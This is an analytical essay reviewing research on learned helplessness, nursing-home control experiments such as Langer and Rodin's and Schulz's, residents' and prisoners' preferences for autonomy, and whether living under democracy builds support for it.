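During the uncontrollable runs, every attempt doubled the length of the tone, yet people kept trying more often than not. Once half the attempts succeeded, trying led to roughly as much noise overall as giving up, but people hardly ever gave up. They also tried just as often to avoid a harmless low tone as the unpleasant one. Wang and Delgado suggest that lacking control had made both tones unpleasant, though people may instead have wanted to solve the puzzle they had been set. In either case, they wanted something besides less noise.

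Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) review the human and animal research in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* and propose that people could learn controllability as a skill, which might help treat depression. This is a hypothesis from a narrative review that does not pool results, and they do not show that such training works. They also wrongly state that researchers first described helplessness in rodents.

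*Learned helplessness in humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory for people, who, unlike dogs, also ask why they have no control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso's review explains that a person may put it down to herself or to her circumstances, to something lasting or temporary, and to something that affects one part of life or all of it. If Margaret thinks that this manager never listens, she may stop complaining to the manager but go on arguing with her daughter. If she thinks that nobody listens to a woman of 84, she may stop asking anyone for anything.

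### Does a passive animal still want to escape?

When Maier and Seligman wrote in 1976 that uncontrollable events undermine motivation, they meant the incentive to act. Roughly, that incentive depends on how much an animal wants an outcome and how much difference it expects its action to make. Suppose ending a shock is worth 10 to a dog, and the dog thinks jumping raises the chance of relief from 20% to 70%. Its incentive to jump is 10 × 0.5, or 5. If it thinks the chance is 20% whatever it does, its incentive is 0, although relief is still worth 10.

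The dogs' other behaviour shows that they still wanted relief. They whimpered and jerked at each shock. When someone opened the door on the far side of the box at the end of the session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across the box and out.

Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, also showed that the passivity could be undone. They took four dogs that had failed to escape on 20 trials in a row, removed the barrier and called to them from the safe side ("Here, boy"). One dog began to escape. The researchers dragged the other three to safety on leashes, 20 to 50 times each, until they started to move on their own. With the barrier back in place, all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, including a test five to ten days later. The study had only four dogs and no untreated ones for comparison. Still,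 dragging a dog to safety teaches it that crossing the box works, and it is hard to see how this could restore a desire for relief that the dog had lost.

The evidence that people's expectations change is more direct. In studies that Maier and Seligman reviewed, students sorted cards against the clock while the experimenter secretly decided whether they succeeded, and they rated their chances before each new attempt. Students who had been through inescapable noise hardly changed their ratings after a success or a failure, while the other students changed theirs a lot. In an earlier experiment with shocks, 60% of the students who had sat passively said they had no control, so there was no point in trying. Hiroto objected that the researchers had told these students in advance that their actions would have no effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that shock teaches helplessness,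 but the students' reason for not acting was still their belief that it would achieve nothing.

If passivity is the brain's default response to prolonged shock, as the 2016 revision proposes, an animal may fail to act without having formed any belief about its chances. Its passivity then shows even less about what it wants. In the old theory, a passive dog wants relief but doesn't expect to get it by acting. In the new one, the dog may want relief while its brainstem inhibits escape. Both theories allow the wish to persist, so passivity alone doesn't show that people are content.

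But a dog can want a shock to stop without wanting control. A dog that jumps out of the box would presumably be just as pleased if the experimenter turned off the current. In the shock box the dog can get relief only by acting, so the experiment can't separate the two wishes. Wang and Delgado's experiment with a harmless tone comes closer, because people worked to avoid a sound they hardly minded.

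### Why shock is a poor model of comfortable dependence

Margaret's life in the care home is mostly comfortable. Her meals and washing are done for her, and nothing bad happens when she leaves a decision to the staff. The revised theory explains passivity as a response to prolonged bad events, so it may not apply to her if she is passive because life is easy. Baratta and colleagues add that someone who has only ever had good experiences may never gain the protection that control gives against bad ones.

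The closest laboratory equivalent to comfort is food that comes whatever the animal does. In 1973 researchers found that pigeons fed this way were slower to learn to peck a key for food than pigeons that had worked for their food. Critics replied that the pigeons given free food had learned to stand beside the hopper, and that pecking in this set-up was largely a reflex. A 1974 follow-up addressed some of these objections and got the same result. The pigeons were slow to learn how to get food, but nobody supposed that they had stopped wanting it.

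Seligman and Maier's experiment was also too short to model years of lost control. Its dogs received less than four minutes of shock in total, in one session, whereas a person may live under someone else's decisions for ten years. In that time she can befriend the staff, hear many good reasons for the rules and lose the skills she needs to decide for herself. The dogs had never managed their own affairs, and nobody could tell them that the arrangement was for their own good.

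More seriously, these experiments could hardly have produced an adaptive preference. The fox can decide that the grapes are sour because he doesn't know how they taste. A dog that has felt a strong electric shock knows that it hurts, and no amount of exposure is likely to make the dog prefer it. Experimenters chose shock and loud noise because animals and people reliably want them to stop. The experiments are therefore good for showing that a wish can survive inaction, but almost useless for finding out whether a milder wish, such as choosing one's own breakfast, fades when somebody else keeps providing a good one.

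## What happened when nursing-home residents were given control, and when it ended?

Nursing homes are a better place than a shock box to study comfortable dependence, because in many of them residents get a good breakfast every morning that somebody else has chosen. In the 1970s the American psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. If so, giving them some decisions back should undo part of the damage. They tested this idea on 91 residents of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

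### Two speeches and a plant

According to the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers picked two floors because their residents were similar, then chose at random which floor would get which treatment. The 47 residents on the fourth floor got more responsibility, and the 44 on the second floor served as the comparison.

The home's administrator called a meeting in the lounge of each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they should decide how to arrange their furniture, whom to visit and how to spend their time, and that they should speak up if they wanted something changed. Each resident could then pick a small plant from a box and be responsible for looking after it, or decline one. The home was showing a film on two nights the following week, and residents could choose which night to go or not go at all.

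The speech on the second floor covered much the same topics but stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. A nurse handed each resident a plant and said that the nurses would water it. Residents heard that the staff would tell them which night to see the film. A few days later the administrator visited everybody on both floors and repeated part of the message, so both groups got about the same attention.

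Residents of the fourth floor gained very little real power. People on both floors could visit others, and nobody on the fourth floor got a vote on the budget or staffing. If control means being able to make a difference, residents there gained it over a plant, the night they saw a film and perhaps how the home handled complaints. The floors differed mostly in what the administrator told residents about their own role.

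A research assistant questioned residents a week before the meetings and again three weeks after them, without knowing which speech each floor had heard. Nurses, who also did not know about the treatments, rated how alert, sociable and active the residents were. The World Database of Happiness converted the happiness scores to a ten-point scale, on which the fourth floor rose from 6.31 to 6.65 and the second floor fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference between these changes was statistically significant. On the fourth floor, 48% of residents said they felt happier, compared with 25% on the second floor.

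Langer and Rodin also recorded what residents did. More fourth-floor residents went to the film, but they could choose their night and so were more likely to be free. Ten of them entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one person from the second floor. To estimate how much residents moved around, the researchers put white tape on the wheels of some wheelchairs and checked how dirty it got in a day, but they found no reliable difference between the floors.

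Langer and Rodin added up the ratings and judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents they could score had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor, where they judged that 71% had become more debilitated. That is a remarkable decline for three weeks, and it fits poorly with the small drop in happiness. The speech to the second floor may have done harm, since it told residents that others would look after them. Without a third floor that heard no speech, Langer and Rodin could not tell how much of the gap came from the fourth floor improving and how much from the second floor declining.

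They also asked residents how much control they had over their lives in the home, and the ratings on the fourth floor did not rise significantly. About a fifth of the residents did not understand the question. So the experiment did not establish that people felt more in control, which was supposed to cause the other effects.

### Eighteen months and a correction

Rodin and Langer went back to the home after eighteen months. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable, and their health had held up better. But of the 52 people the nurses had first rated, only 26 still lived there. The rest had died, moved or gone home, so the comparison covers about a dozen people per floor, and differences in who left and who stayed could have affected either group's results.

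The study became famous for the difference in death rates between the two floors. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). In the eighteen months before the experiment, about 25% of the home's residents had died.

Rodin and Langer originally gave this difference a *z*-score of 3.14. A *z*-score measures how many standard errors a result is from no difference. Chance alone produces one at least this large, in either direction, about twice in a thousand tries. In 1978 the journal published a correction that changed the figure to 1.73, which chance produces about eight times in a hundred, more than the five researchers usually accept. The correction describes the outcome as "only marginally significant" and recommends more caution about the deaths.

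In *Hotels and houseplants*, an article for *The Skeptic*, Hall counts more than 900 citations of the 1977 paper and possibly three of the correction. The psychologist James Coyne, an emeritus professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected in 2014 on the website *Science-Based Medicine* that newspapers and textbooks still repeated the study uncritically. He wrote that any effect on deaths was probably spurious and had disappeared with the correction.

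Coyne is right that nobody should claim that a houseplant halves an old person's risk of dying. But Hall goes too far in concluding from the corrected score that there was no true effect. The correction lowered the confidence that the deaths justify, but it did not change the number of deaths. The death rates differ by about 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 points in favour of the second floor to 32 points in favour of the fourth. The data are compatible with no benefit and also with a very large one. A study this small could hardly have settled the matter either way.

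Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 91 residents as if each had been randomly assigned, when only the two floors were. As Hall points out, one floor may have had better staff, more sun or healthier people. Langer and Rodin tried to choose similar floors, and they removed any constant difference that already existed by comparing each resident's scores before and after the speeches. But they could not remove the effects of events that happened on only one floor during the study. If flu had spread on the second floor one winter, it might have killed several residents, and the analysis would have counted each death as separate evidence that dependence was harmful.

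### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment avoided the problem with assigning whole floors by randomly assigning 40 individual residents of a retirement home to four groups. Schiamberg, Chin and Spell (1985) describe the design in *The Ecology of Older Adult Locus of Control, Mindlessness, and Self-Esteem*, which surveys earlier studies of control in old age. For about two months, college students visited three of the groups. Residents in the first group decided how often the student came and how long each visit lasted. Those in the second knew in advance when the student would come and for how long, but could not change it. Students dropped in on the third group at random and did not visit the fourth.

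Schulz gave the second and third groups about as many hours of company as the first group chose, much as Seligman and Maier had matched the shocks their dogs received. If only company mattered, all three groups should have done equally well.

In Schulz's study, nursing-home residents who controlled when they were visited became healthier, more active and more hopeful than those who had random visits or none. But residents who only knew when the visits would happen did just as well as those who controlled them. For example, a resident whose daughter comes every Tuesday at three may have no control over the visit, but she can look forward to it and prepare for it. She couldn't do either if her daughter came at random. Schulz's results suggest that people who control pleasant events benefit mainly because they know when the events will happen.

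The students then stopped visiting. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended, and reported the results in 1978. None of the benefits had lasted, and the two groups that had gained from the visits now seemed no better off than the other two, or worse off. Their health and zest for life had declined sharply, while the other two groups had stayed about the same.

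Both groups that declined had lost something they could count on. Their decline does not prove that getting control and losing it hurts more than never getting it, though Wortman and Brehm's theory would predict something like that, because people who have come to expect control have more to lose. The group that had only known the timetable never controlled the visits, yet it declined too. The loss of company can't be the whole explanation either, since the residents with random visits lost just as much company and stayed stable.

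The groups were again very small, with about ten people each at the start, and the researchers did not measure anyone between the end of the visits and the 24-month check. A few strokes in two years could make a group of ten appear to have declined sharply. Random assignment makes it unlikely that such chance events would affect only the two groups that had benefited, but it does not rule this out.

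### Why one gain lasted and the other did not

The two follow-ups had conflicting results, which a difference between the treatments could explain. In Hamden, the administrator had told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for their own lives. This remained true after the researchers left, or at least nobody contradicted it, and the residents' plants still needed watering. Schulz's residents had control only over a student's visits, and those visits ended.

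Schulz and Hanusa explained the difference by how people account for having control, the same idea that Abramson and colleagues used to revise helplessness theory. A resident in Hamden could conclude that she was a capable person who ran her own life, a reason that lies in her, lasts, and covers most of what she does. A resident choosing visiting times could conclude only that a friendly student was letting her choose, so she lost her reason for thinking that she controlled anything when the student left.

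This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. Rodin and Langer did not show that fourth-floor residents kept a stronger sense of responsibility, and the first study's only question about control had failed. They thought the treatment might have started other processes. A resident who starts rearranging her furniture and talking to people is more pleasant to look after, so nurses may chat with her more, which encourages her to do more. The staff could then have kept the gain going even if the residents' view of themselves had not changed.

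The studies also differed in ways unrelated to control. They took place in different homes and used different measures. Rodin and Langer followed up after eighteen months, while Schulz and Hanusa first followed up after two years. The Hamden gains might have faded too by then.

This comparison suggests that if a home lets Margaret plan the menus for a three-month trial and then hands the job back to the kitchen, she could end up worse off than if the trial had never begun. Schulz and Hanusa also treated this as an ethical problem for researchers, because they could not know beforehand that ending a kind intervention might do harm.

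### Was it control that helped?

Extra attention, the obvious alternative explanation, accounts for little of the benefit. The administrator gave both floors in Hamden similar attention, and Schulz's group with random visits got as much company as the other visited groups but did not benefit.

The expectations of the staff are harder to dismiss. The administrator knew which floor was supposed to do better, gave both speeches and went on running the home. In *Psych science*, a 2014 thread on a mailing list for psychology teachers, Stuart McKelvie, a psychologist at Bishop's University in Quebec, reported that he had reread both Hamden papers and found no serious errors. He noted that the raters did not know who had received which treatment, and that the deaths had surprised Rodin and Langer. Keeping the raters unaware protects the ratings from wishful thinking by the nurses, but the administrator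 could still have treated residents on the fourth floor more warmly. McKelvie also said that the question of replication remained open.

Coyne suggested that residents with plants may simply have changed their health habits, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes. Its columnist, Tim Mullaney, noticed while housesitting how much bending and carrying it took to look after someone else's plants and dog. Caring for one small potted plant would provide little exercise, but the fourth-floor residents were busier overall. If being busy improved their health, a compulsory exercise class might have helped as much as the speech.

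Coyne also told *The New York Times* that the study would not meet modern standards, but conceded that the same was true of much research from the 1970s, including some of Coyne's own. That seems fair. Langer and Rodin ran a promising pilot study, and people were wrong to treat it as an established finding.

### Later attempts

Several researchers tried similar treatments, and George Banziger and Sharon Roush added a control group, which Langer and Rodin had lacked. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, they worked with 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio. One group heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder outside their window. Another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and the third was the control group. The residents with feeders became happier, which makes it less likely that the Hamden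 result came only from a discouraging speech on the second floor.

*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14 residents. As in the Hamden study, one group heard a message about personal control and the other heard about the home's commitment to their care. The first group was also given opportunities to choose. Its members reported having had more control, which the Hamden study had not clearly shown, and they ended with higher self-esteem and felt more competent. But one experiment with 28 people is too small to show how large the effect is, and the residents rated themselves after hearing a speech about how capable they were, which may have influenced their answers.

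Larger and more careful trials have mostly tested something slightly different from giving residents control. Roos, Silén and colleagues (2016), in *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities*, randomised care units at 12 Swedish facilities, a great improvement on comparing two floors. They trained caregivers in Sweden's official values for elderly care (dignity and well-being) and asked residents whether they felt empowered. Even a large benefit could come from kinder staff, with residents deciding no more than before. In Pittsburgh, *Improving Quality of Life in Nursing Homes* (2014) tested care plans based on structured interviews with residents. It covered only three homes, and a member of the research team wrote the plans, so it is unclear whether ordinary staff could have done the same.

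A Danish project came closer to giving residents control over their own days than Langer and Rodin had, who decided for residents that they should want a plant and a film. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, set out a plan for 55 frail residents of nine homes. They asked each resident which daily activities mattered most and built a programme around the answers. They measured how much autonomy residents felt they had at the start and after 12 and 24 weeks, but not how much they wanted.

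*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (2023) pooled 141 results from 19 quantitative reports on aged care. Residents who felt more autonomy tended to do better (a correlation of 0.33), and those who felt controlled tended to do somewhat worse (−0.16). The link with autonomy is moderate by the standards of psychology and accounts for about 11% of the variation in how well residents were doing. It is unclear whether autonomy itself makes residents do better, because a woman who can still walk to the dining room, for example, has more choice about when to eat and also feels better because she can walk.

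Some homes have since reorganised daily life altogether. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026), a review of how social arrangements affect ageing, describes an American facility that let residents decide, for example, when to get up and have breakfast. It also reports that adverse health events fell after a home adopted a more homelike layout and routine. Such a reform changes the building, the staff's habits and the residents' freedom at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of control any better than the Hamden study did. The review still cites Langer and Rodin as having demonstrated health benefits, without mentioning the correction.

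### Better off is not the same as wanting control

None of the main experiments measured whether residents wanted control. Langer and Rodin measured happiness, alertness and activity, and Schulz measured health, activity and hope. The fourth-floor residents, who were given more control, may have become happier because they had wanted it all along without saying so, or because their desire for it had faded and returned. If self-determination theory is right, control could also have made them happier even if they had no desire for it.

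The residents' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Many took part in activities when the administrator invited them to, which makes it unlikely that years of dependence had left them indifferent to everything. But guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar gave them no control over the home. The administrator had also told them, first in front of their neighbours and then in private, that they ought to take responsibility, so by Lukes's test their response was not a free choice. A resident who wanted only a quiet life might have chosen a plant to be polite.

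The fourth floor's average would also rise if most residents enjoyed choosing and a few found it a burden. Schiamberg and colleagues report that other researchers had already asked for studies to take account of how much each person wants control. They warn that old people who insist on handling a crisis alone can end up miserable, and that hoping for control may be pointless where illness or poverty has ruled it out.

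They also note that believing one has control often matters more than exercising it. They cite a 1979 survey in which more than 60% of retired people believed they had retired voluntarily, even though retirement was not a matter of free choice. If such a belief is enough to make people happier, a home could raise its residents' spirits with an encouraging speech while still making every important decision itself. The gains in Hamden may have come from this kind of belief, since the residents there received little besides the speech and a plant.

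Some of Schulz's residents had chosen when their student visitors came, and then lost both the visitors and the choice. They would have been ideal people to ask whether they still wanted control. If they had asked for the students to come back, or complained that nobody consulted them any more, that would have been good evidence that they did. Schulz and Hanusa instead measured how ill and how lively the residents were.

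## Do people who live for years in institutions still want to decide for themselves?

Other researchers did ask residents what they wanted, though most asked only once. Kane and colleagues (1997), in *Everyday matters in the lives of nursing home residents*, interviewed 135 residents of 45 American homes, all with minds clear enough to answer. Residents rated how important choice and control were to them in ten areas of daily life, and how satisfied they were with the control they had. They cared about deciding when to go to bed and get up, what to eat, who shared their room, how to spend their money, and when to use the telephone or go out, but they were not very satisfied with their control.

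Kane and colleagues also interviewed 134 nursing assistants, who agreed that control mattered to residents but thought residents were unlikely to get it. The assistants underestimated how much the telephone and personal spending mattered to residents, and overestimated how much visitors and the home's organised activities did.

Residents and staff both want residents to have more control, but neither group expects it to happen, which Kane and colleagues call a "self-defeating cycle." Suppose Margaret would like to stay up for a late film. She doesn't ask because she assumes the night staff would refuse. The night carer would happily let her, but never offers because he assumes the routine can't change. Since nobody asks or offers, both go on thinking it can't be done. Margaret is resigned, but anyone who only watched her would think she was content.

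If the wish for control faded with time, long-stay residents should have cared about it less than short-stay ones. From each home the researchers picked the chair of the residents' council and, at random, one short-stay and one long-stay resident. They reported no difference between short-stay and long-stay residents, and residents' characteristics did not explain the pattern of answers. But with 45 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Also, many short-stay residents are recovering from an operation and expect to go home, so they are a poor guide to what long-stay residents were like when they arrived. The council chairs, a third of the sample, had taken on the job of speaking for other residents and probably wanted a say more than most.

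Later studies mostly agree that residents want control. In *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, Schweighart, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 51 articles, looking separately at ten that used one standard needs questionnaire. Over half of the other 41 showed that residents wanted to do things for themselves, have a say in decisions and keep as much autonomy as they could. Their wishes ranged from choosing their clothes to choosing their doctor, and some wanted to move out. The reviewers recorded only the five most common wishes from each quantitative study, so they may have undercounted the studies in which residents wanted control. Residents differed in how much control they wanted over their care. Some wanted to make every decision themselves, many wanted their families to have a say, and others preferred to leave the final decision to the staff or a doctor.

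### Do residents give the same answers later?

Only two of the 28 quantitative studies in that review followed residents over time. The best evidence on change comes from the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory, a questionnaire that asks residents to rate the importance of many everyday preferences. *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* (2018) used it to interview 255 residents of 28 homes in the eastern United States twice, three months apart. On average, 59% of residents gave the same rating both times, and 82% did not switch between important and not important.

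Chance could account for some of the agreement in the second figure. If 90% of residents call something important at each interview, 82% will give matching answers even if each person's two answers are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only 16 of the 72 preferences were that popular, so chance can't explain the whole average. For those 16, high agreement mainly shows that nearly everyone still thought them important. That is still useful here, because a widespread loss of interest would have lowered the agreement.

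*The impact of nursing home residents' characteristics on ratings of importance* (Heid, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) tracked how 255 residents rated the importance of 27 preferences related to autonomy over three months. Most residents' ratings stayed stable, and neither health nor background consistently predicted whose would change. A longer study, *The Stability of Nursing Home Residents' Ratings of Importance of Recreation Preferences* (2022), followed 161 residents for a year and found their answers highly stable. However, it covered leisure activities, such as being around pets, so it doesn't show whether residents' wish to run their own lives was equally stable.

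All these people already lived in a nursing home at the first interview, so their wish for control might have faded before then. Wu and Rong (2020), in *Relocation experiences of the elderly to a long-term care facility in Taiwan*, interviewed 16 people who had moved in within the past year. Fear of losing their autonomy was a major reason they resisted the move. Some also said they had decided to accept it because they needed constant care. This is closer to Colburn's character planning than to the fox and the grapes, since these people knew what they were giving up and why. Resistance and acceptance did not come in a clear order, and some people described both.

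Losing physical abilities does not seem to end the wish for independence quickly. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, not specifically nursing-home residents, for 24 weeks. Of the 63 whose answers the researchers could compare throughout, 54 kept the same view of how important it was to remain independent. The share who called independence important fell from 86% of the 82 people at the start to 79% of the 64 remaining at the end.

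### Residents who don't complain

Residents seem to adapt most clearly to food. Werkander Harstäde, Andersson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 studies in *Mealtime situations in nursing homes from the residents' perspective* and report that residents grew familiar with food they had not especially liked and began to prefer it. This could be an adaptive preference, though people also come to like most things they eat often. Either way, residents can learn to like a home's food and still want a choice, and those in these studies wanted to choose what they ate, where and with whom. Many would have paid extra to do so. One of the studies surveyed 104 residents in Texas about how they wanted their meals served, and their length of stay did not predict their answers.

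Residents who had little choice of food felt suppressed, but few complained because they would have been ashamed to seem ungrateful. Some did not ask for a second helping they wanted when the staff looked busy. Residents could also have a practical reason to keep quiet, since in some homes the staff rewarded "good" behaviour with a place at a good table and made badly behaved residents sit alone. Kuran's theory of preference falsification was about governments, but a resident who needs the staff's goodwill to sit with others at dinner has a similar reason to say that the food is fine.

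In *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on hospice and palliative care*, most of the residents interviewed said they felt stressed or sad, but also said they were largely satisfied and had no particular requests. Many did not understand being asked about requests, because making one seemed absurd to them. One said, "It won't be met, so I don't ask," and added that life had taught them this. On a questionnaire with a "no requests" box, this person would have been counted as content.

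Others may have changed what they want. According to McKnight's, researchers who studied why residents' preferences vary noticed that some residents adjusted their preferences to what they thought was possible in the home, and proposed studying this further. This seems to be the closest anyone in this literature has come to observing an adaptive preference form. Such a change is hard to distinguish from resignation, because a resident who has stopped asking for a late breakfast may tell an interviewer that late breakfasts don't matter to her just to end the discussion.

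Studies of how residents' opinions differ with length of stay give mixed results. *Personal and Organizational Factors as Predictors of Life Satisfaction Among Older Adults* found that residents who had been in long-term care longer were more satisfied, and suggests that people feel more at home after more than a year there. In *Institutional Place Identity and Life Adaptation among Elderly People in Taiwan*, residents who had stayed for over five years identified with the place more than those who had stayed for under one. But *Older adults' perspectives on their residential care homes* found that longer-staying residents were less happy with the entertainment and with how safely the home kept their belongings, although length of stay explained little of the difference. All three compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so the long-stayers may have been the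 ones who liked the home from the start.

### Giving up some decisions willingly

Some residents hand over decisions without feeling that they have lost anything. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* quotes one who could no longer manage alone and added, "I didn't want to," and another who called dependence "a feeling of safety." Residents in one study did not mind staff preparing and serving their food, because they felt they had chosen to give that up. Others quoted in the review complained that they were "controlled around the clock," or had to follow the same rules as everyone else whatever they could still do for themselves. The difference seems to be whether they chose to hand the decision over.

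The review, which covers 30 reports and 2,668 people, gives this reading some support. Autonomy was linked to wellness (0.33) and at least as strongly to residents' willingness to rely on staff (0.39), so wanting control and accepting help need not conflict. Residents who felt controlled had worse psychological well-being (−0.28), but their physical well-being was no different (0.02).

These are correlations, and the reviewers found only two randomised trials, which were too different to combine. One reduced residents' anxiety and the other increased their physical activity. The pooled measure of autonomy is also very broad, since some studies included feeling capable and feeling close to others. When the reviewers looked only at whether residents felt that others supported their autonomy, the correlation was 0.26. None of these figures measures how much residents wanted control.

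### Long-term prisoners

Most prisoners are neither old nor frail, so if their wish for control fades, illness is less likely to be the reason. *Asylums* (1961), the classic account of how institutions affect the people who live in them, draws on the year the sociologist Erving Goffman spent observing a large mental hospital in Washington. Goffman used the term "total institution" for places such as prisons, asylums and monasteries, where people sleep, work and spend their free time under one authority and on one timetable, cut off from everybody else. Inmates have to ask permission for things that adults outside do freely, such as making a phone call.

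Goffman described several ways inmates adapt to life in an institution. Some withdraw, and some refuse to cooperate. Others build a fairly contented life from what the institution provides, or adopt the staff's view of them. Most mix these approaches to stay out of trouble. Goffman also closely studied the small, forbidden arrangements inmates used to get around the rules. Inmates who went to such lengths to control some part of their lives presumably still wanted to decide for themselves.

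Later writers used "institutionalisation" for the way long confinement changes people's habits. *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration* (Haney, 2001) describes it as gradual. Most prisoners find it painful to give up their own choices, and some never adjust. Over time, others find it more or less natural that somebody else decides, and come to rely on the prison to organise their day. In rare and extreme cases, people lose the ability to start things on their own and feel very uncomfortable when they regain their freedom. Unlike most of the care-home evidence, this describes people who might turn down control if offered it. Haney also stresses that these effects vary from person to person and, in a passage that LibreTexts reprints, that they are often reversible.

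Studies that followed prisoners over time found less damage than this account might suggest. *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates* (Zamble, 1992) tracked 25 long-term inmates for more than seven years from the start of their sentences and found no evidence of general deterioration. An earlier study of 122 inmates in Ontario, *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates*, found that many were severely distressed at first but few had lasting emotional problems. The inmates' behaviour also improved very little.

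Zamble's measures of behaviour, emotions and thinking show that prisoners settle down, but not what they would choose if they could. A man who was miserable in his first month and calm in his fifth year may have stopped caring who unlocks his door, or he may have learned not to think about it. The same uncertainty applies after release, when a man who stands helplessly in a supermarket after fifteen years in prison may be badly out of practice and still want very much to choose his own food.

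### Who is left to answer

Resignation fits the care-home evidence best. When researchers ask, residents say they want control over daily matters, but many neither expect it nor ask for it. A few resist in small ways. Werkander Harstäde and colleagues describe residents who ignored their prescribed diets as a way to have control over their lives. Residents probably do form adaptive preferences about particular things, but few of these studies set out to look for them. The prison evidence is too indirect to support a similar judgement.

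Illness complicates even the care-home result, because surveys can only include people who are able to answer. *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care* (Block and Roberts, 2025) examined 357,321 American residents whose homes recorded their preferences twice in 2019. Roughly 19,000 of them (about 5%) answered for themselves the first time but had a relative or staff member answer the second time, and their cognition had worsened. About 14,000 changed in the other direction. Answers given on someone's behalf are a poor substitute, since Kane's nursing assistants had misjudged what residents cared about.

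Residents whose minds are clear enough to answer surveys may want control more than the others do, in which case the results exaggerate how well the wish lasts. But residents who mind the loss of control most may move out if they can, which would make the wish seem to fade among those who stay. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

Frailty may also directly weaken the wish to decide. *Living with dementia in a nursing home* reports that most of the residents interviewed were content but thought that "you must take things as they are," and several believed they were there only for a while. A woman exhausted by getting dressed may be glad when a carer picks out her clothes, and she might have felt the same at home with a daughter helping her. To find out how much the institution contributes, researchers would have to compare residents with equally frail people who still live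 at home.

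## Does living in a democracy make people want one?

Frailty matters less in research on governments, because a coup takes the vote from healthy people as well as sick ones. Researchers also have far more data, because international surveys have included questions about democracy for decades in more than a hundred countries. Most of this research examines people who gain collective control, to test whether having it makes them want it. If it does, people who lose democracy may gradually stop wanting it, or their children may grow up without wanting it.

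### Comparing generations in the same country

Comparing countries isn't enough to show whether living in a democracy makes people want one. Swedes have long had democracy and support it strongly, but Sweden is also rich, and people who already want democracy are more likely to get it.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, avoided this problem by comparing people in the same country and the same year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy. They used 380,000 observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013.

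In an invented example of such a comparison, researchers survey two countries in 2010, one democratic since 1960 and the other since 1990. In the first, a 60-year-old has had 50 years of democracy and a 30-year-old has had 30. In the second, both have had 20. Suppose support for democracy, on a 100-point scale, is 10 points higher among 60-year-olds than 30-year-olds in the first country but only 2 points higher in the second. The 2 points are the effect of age, and the other 8 are associated with the 20 extra years of democracy, or 0.4 points a year. A country's wealth or a recent scandal would distort this result only if it affected old and young people differently.

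Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. About 8.5 more years of democracy made as much difference as having secondary rather than primary schooling.

However, someone who has lived ten years longer under democracy than another person of the same age has also lived ten years less under another system. Comparing them can't show whether living in a democracy made her want a say or the other person got used to not having one under dictatorship. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln suspects both happen. In Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, she argues that people accept any political system more the longer they live under it, so autocracies also gain support over time.

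### Democracies that work

Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, begin with the poet John Betjeman's line that "our nation stands for democracy and proper drains." They wanted to know how much of people's support for democracy depends on the drains. Their main surveys covered about 560,000 people in 110 countries between 1981 and 2018. For each person they added up the years of democracy:

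*E* = Σ *D*(*t*),

where *D*(*t*) is 1 if the country was a democracy in year *t* and 0 if it was not. The sum runs from the year the person was six to the year of the interview. A 40-year-old interviewed in 2010, in a country that became democratic in 1990, scores 21, counting the first and last years. Acemoglu and colleagues then estimated how much each year adds to a person's support, after allowing for country, age, year of birth, year of interview, gender and size of town.

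Four questions measured support for democracy by asking people what they thought of having a democratic system, a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, army rule, and experts who make decisions instead of the government. Ten more years of democracy raised the combined score by about 4% of a standard deviation, which would move a person in the exact middle of the scores past fewer than two people in every hundred. This small effect is more than a quarter of the gap between Hong Kong and mainland China, which suggests that the gap is small too.

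The effect looks much smaller than the one Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found. In a 2023 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues put the gap between people who had finished high school and those who had not at about 20% of a standard deviation. At 4% a decade, closing that gap would take about 50 years of democracy, compared with the 8.5 years in Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln's schooling comparison. The two papers compare different levels of schooling, so their figures need not match, but the difference is a reason not to rely on either.

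Next, Acemoglu and colleagues separated years in which a democracy did well from years in which it did badly. They did this in several ways, and each time the effect came from the years that went well.

| Kind of success | A year counts as successful if | Effect of ten successful years of democracy on support |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | growth is better than in roughly the worst quarter of cases | 4% of a standard deviation |
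| Control of corruption | corruption is below the median | 4.5% |
| Peace | no internal conflict kills 25 or more people in battle | 5% |
| Public spending | spending is not unusually low for the size of the economy | 8% |

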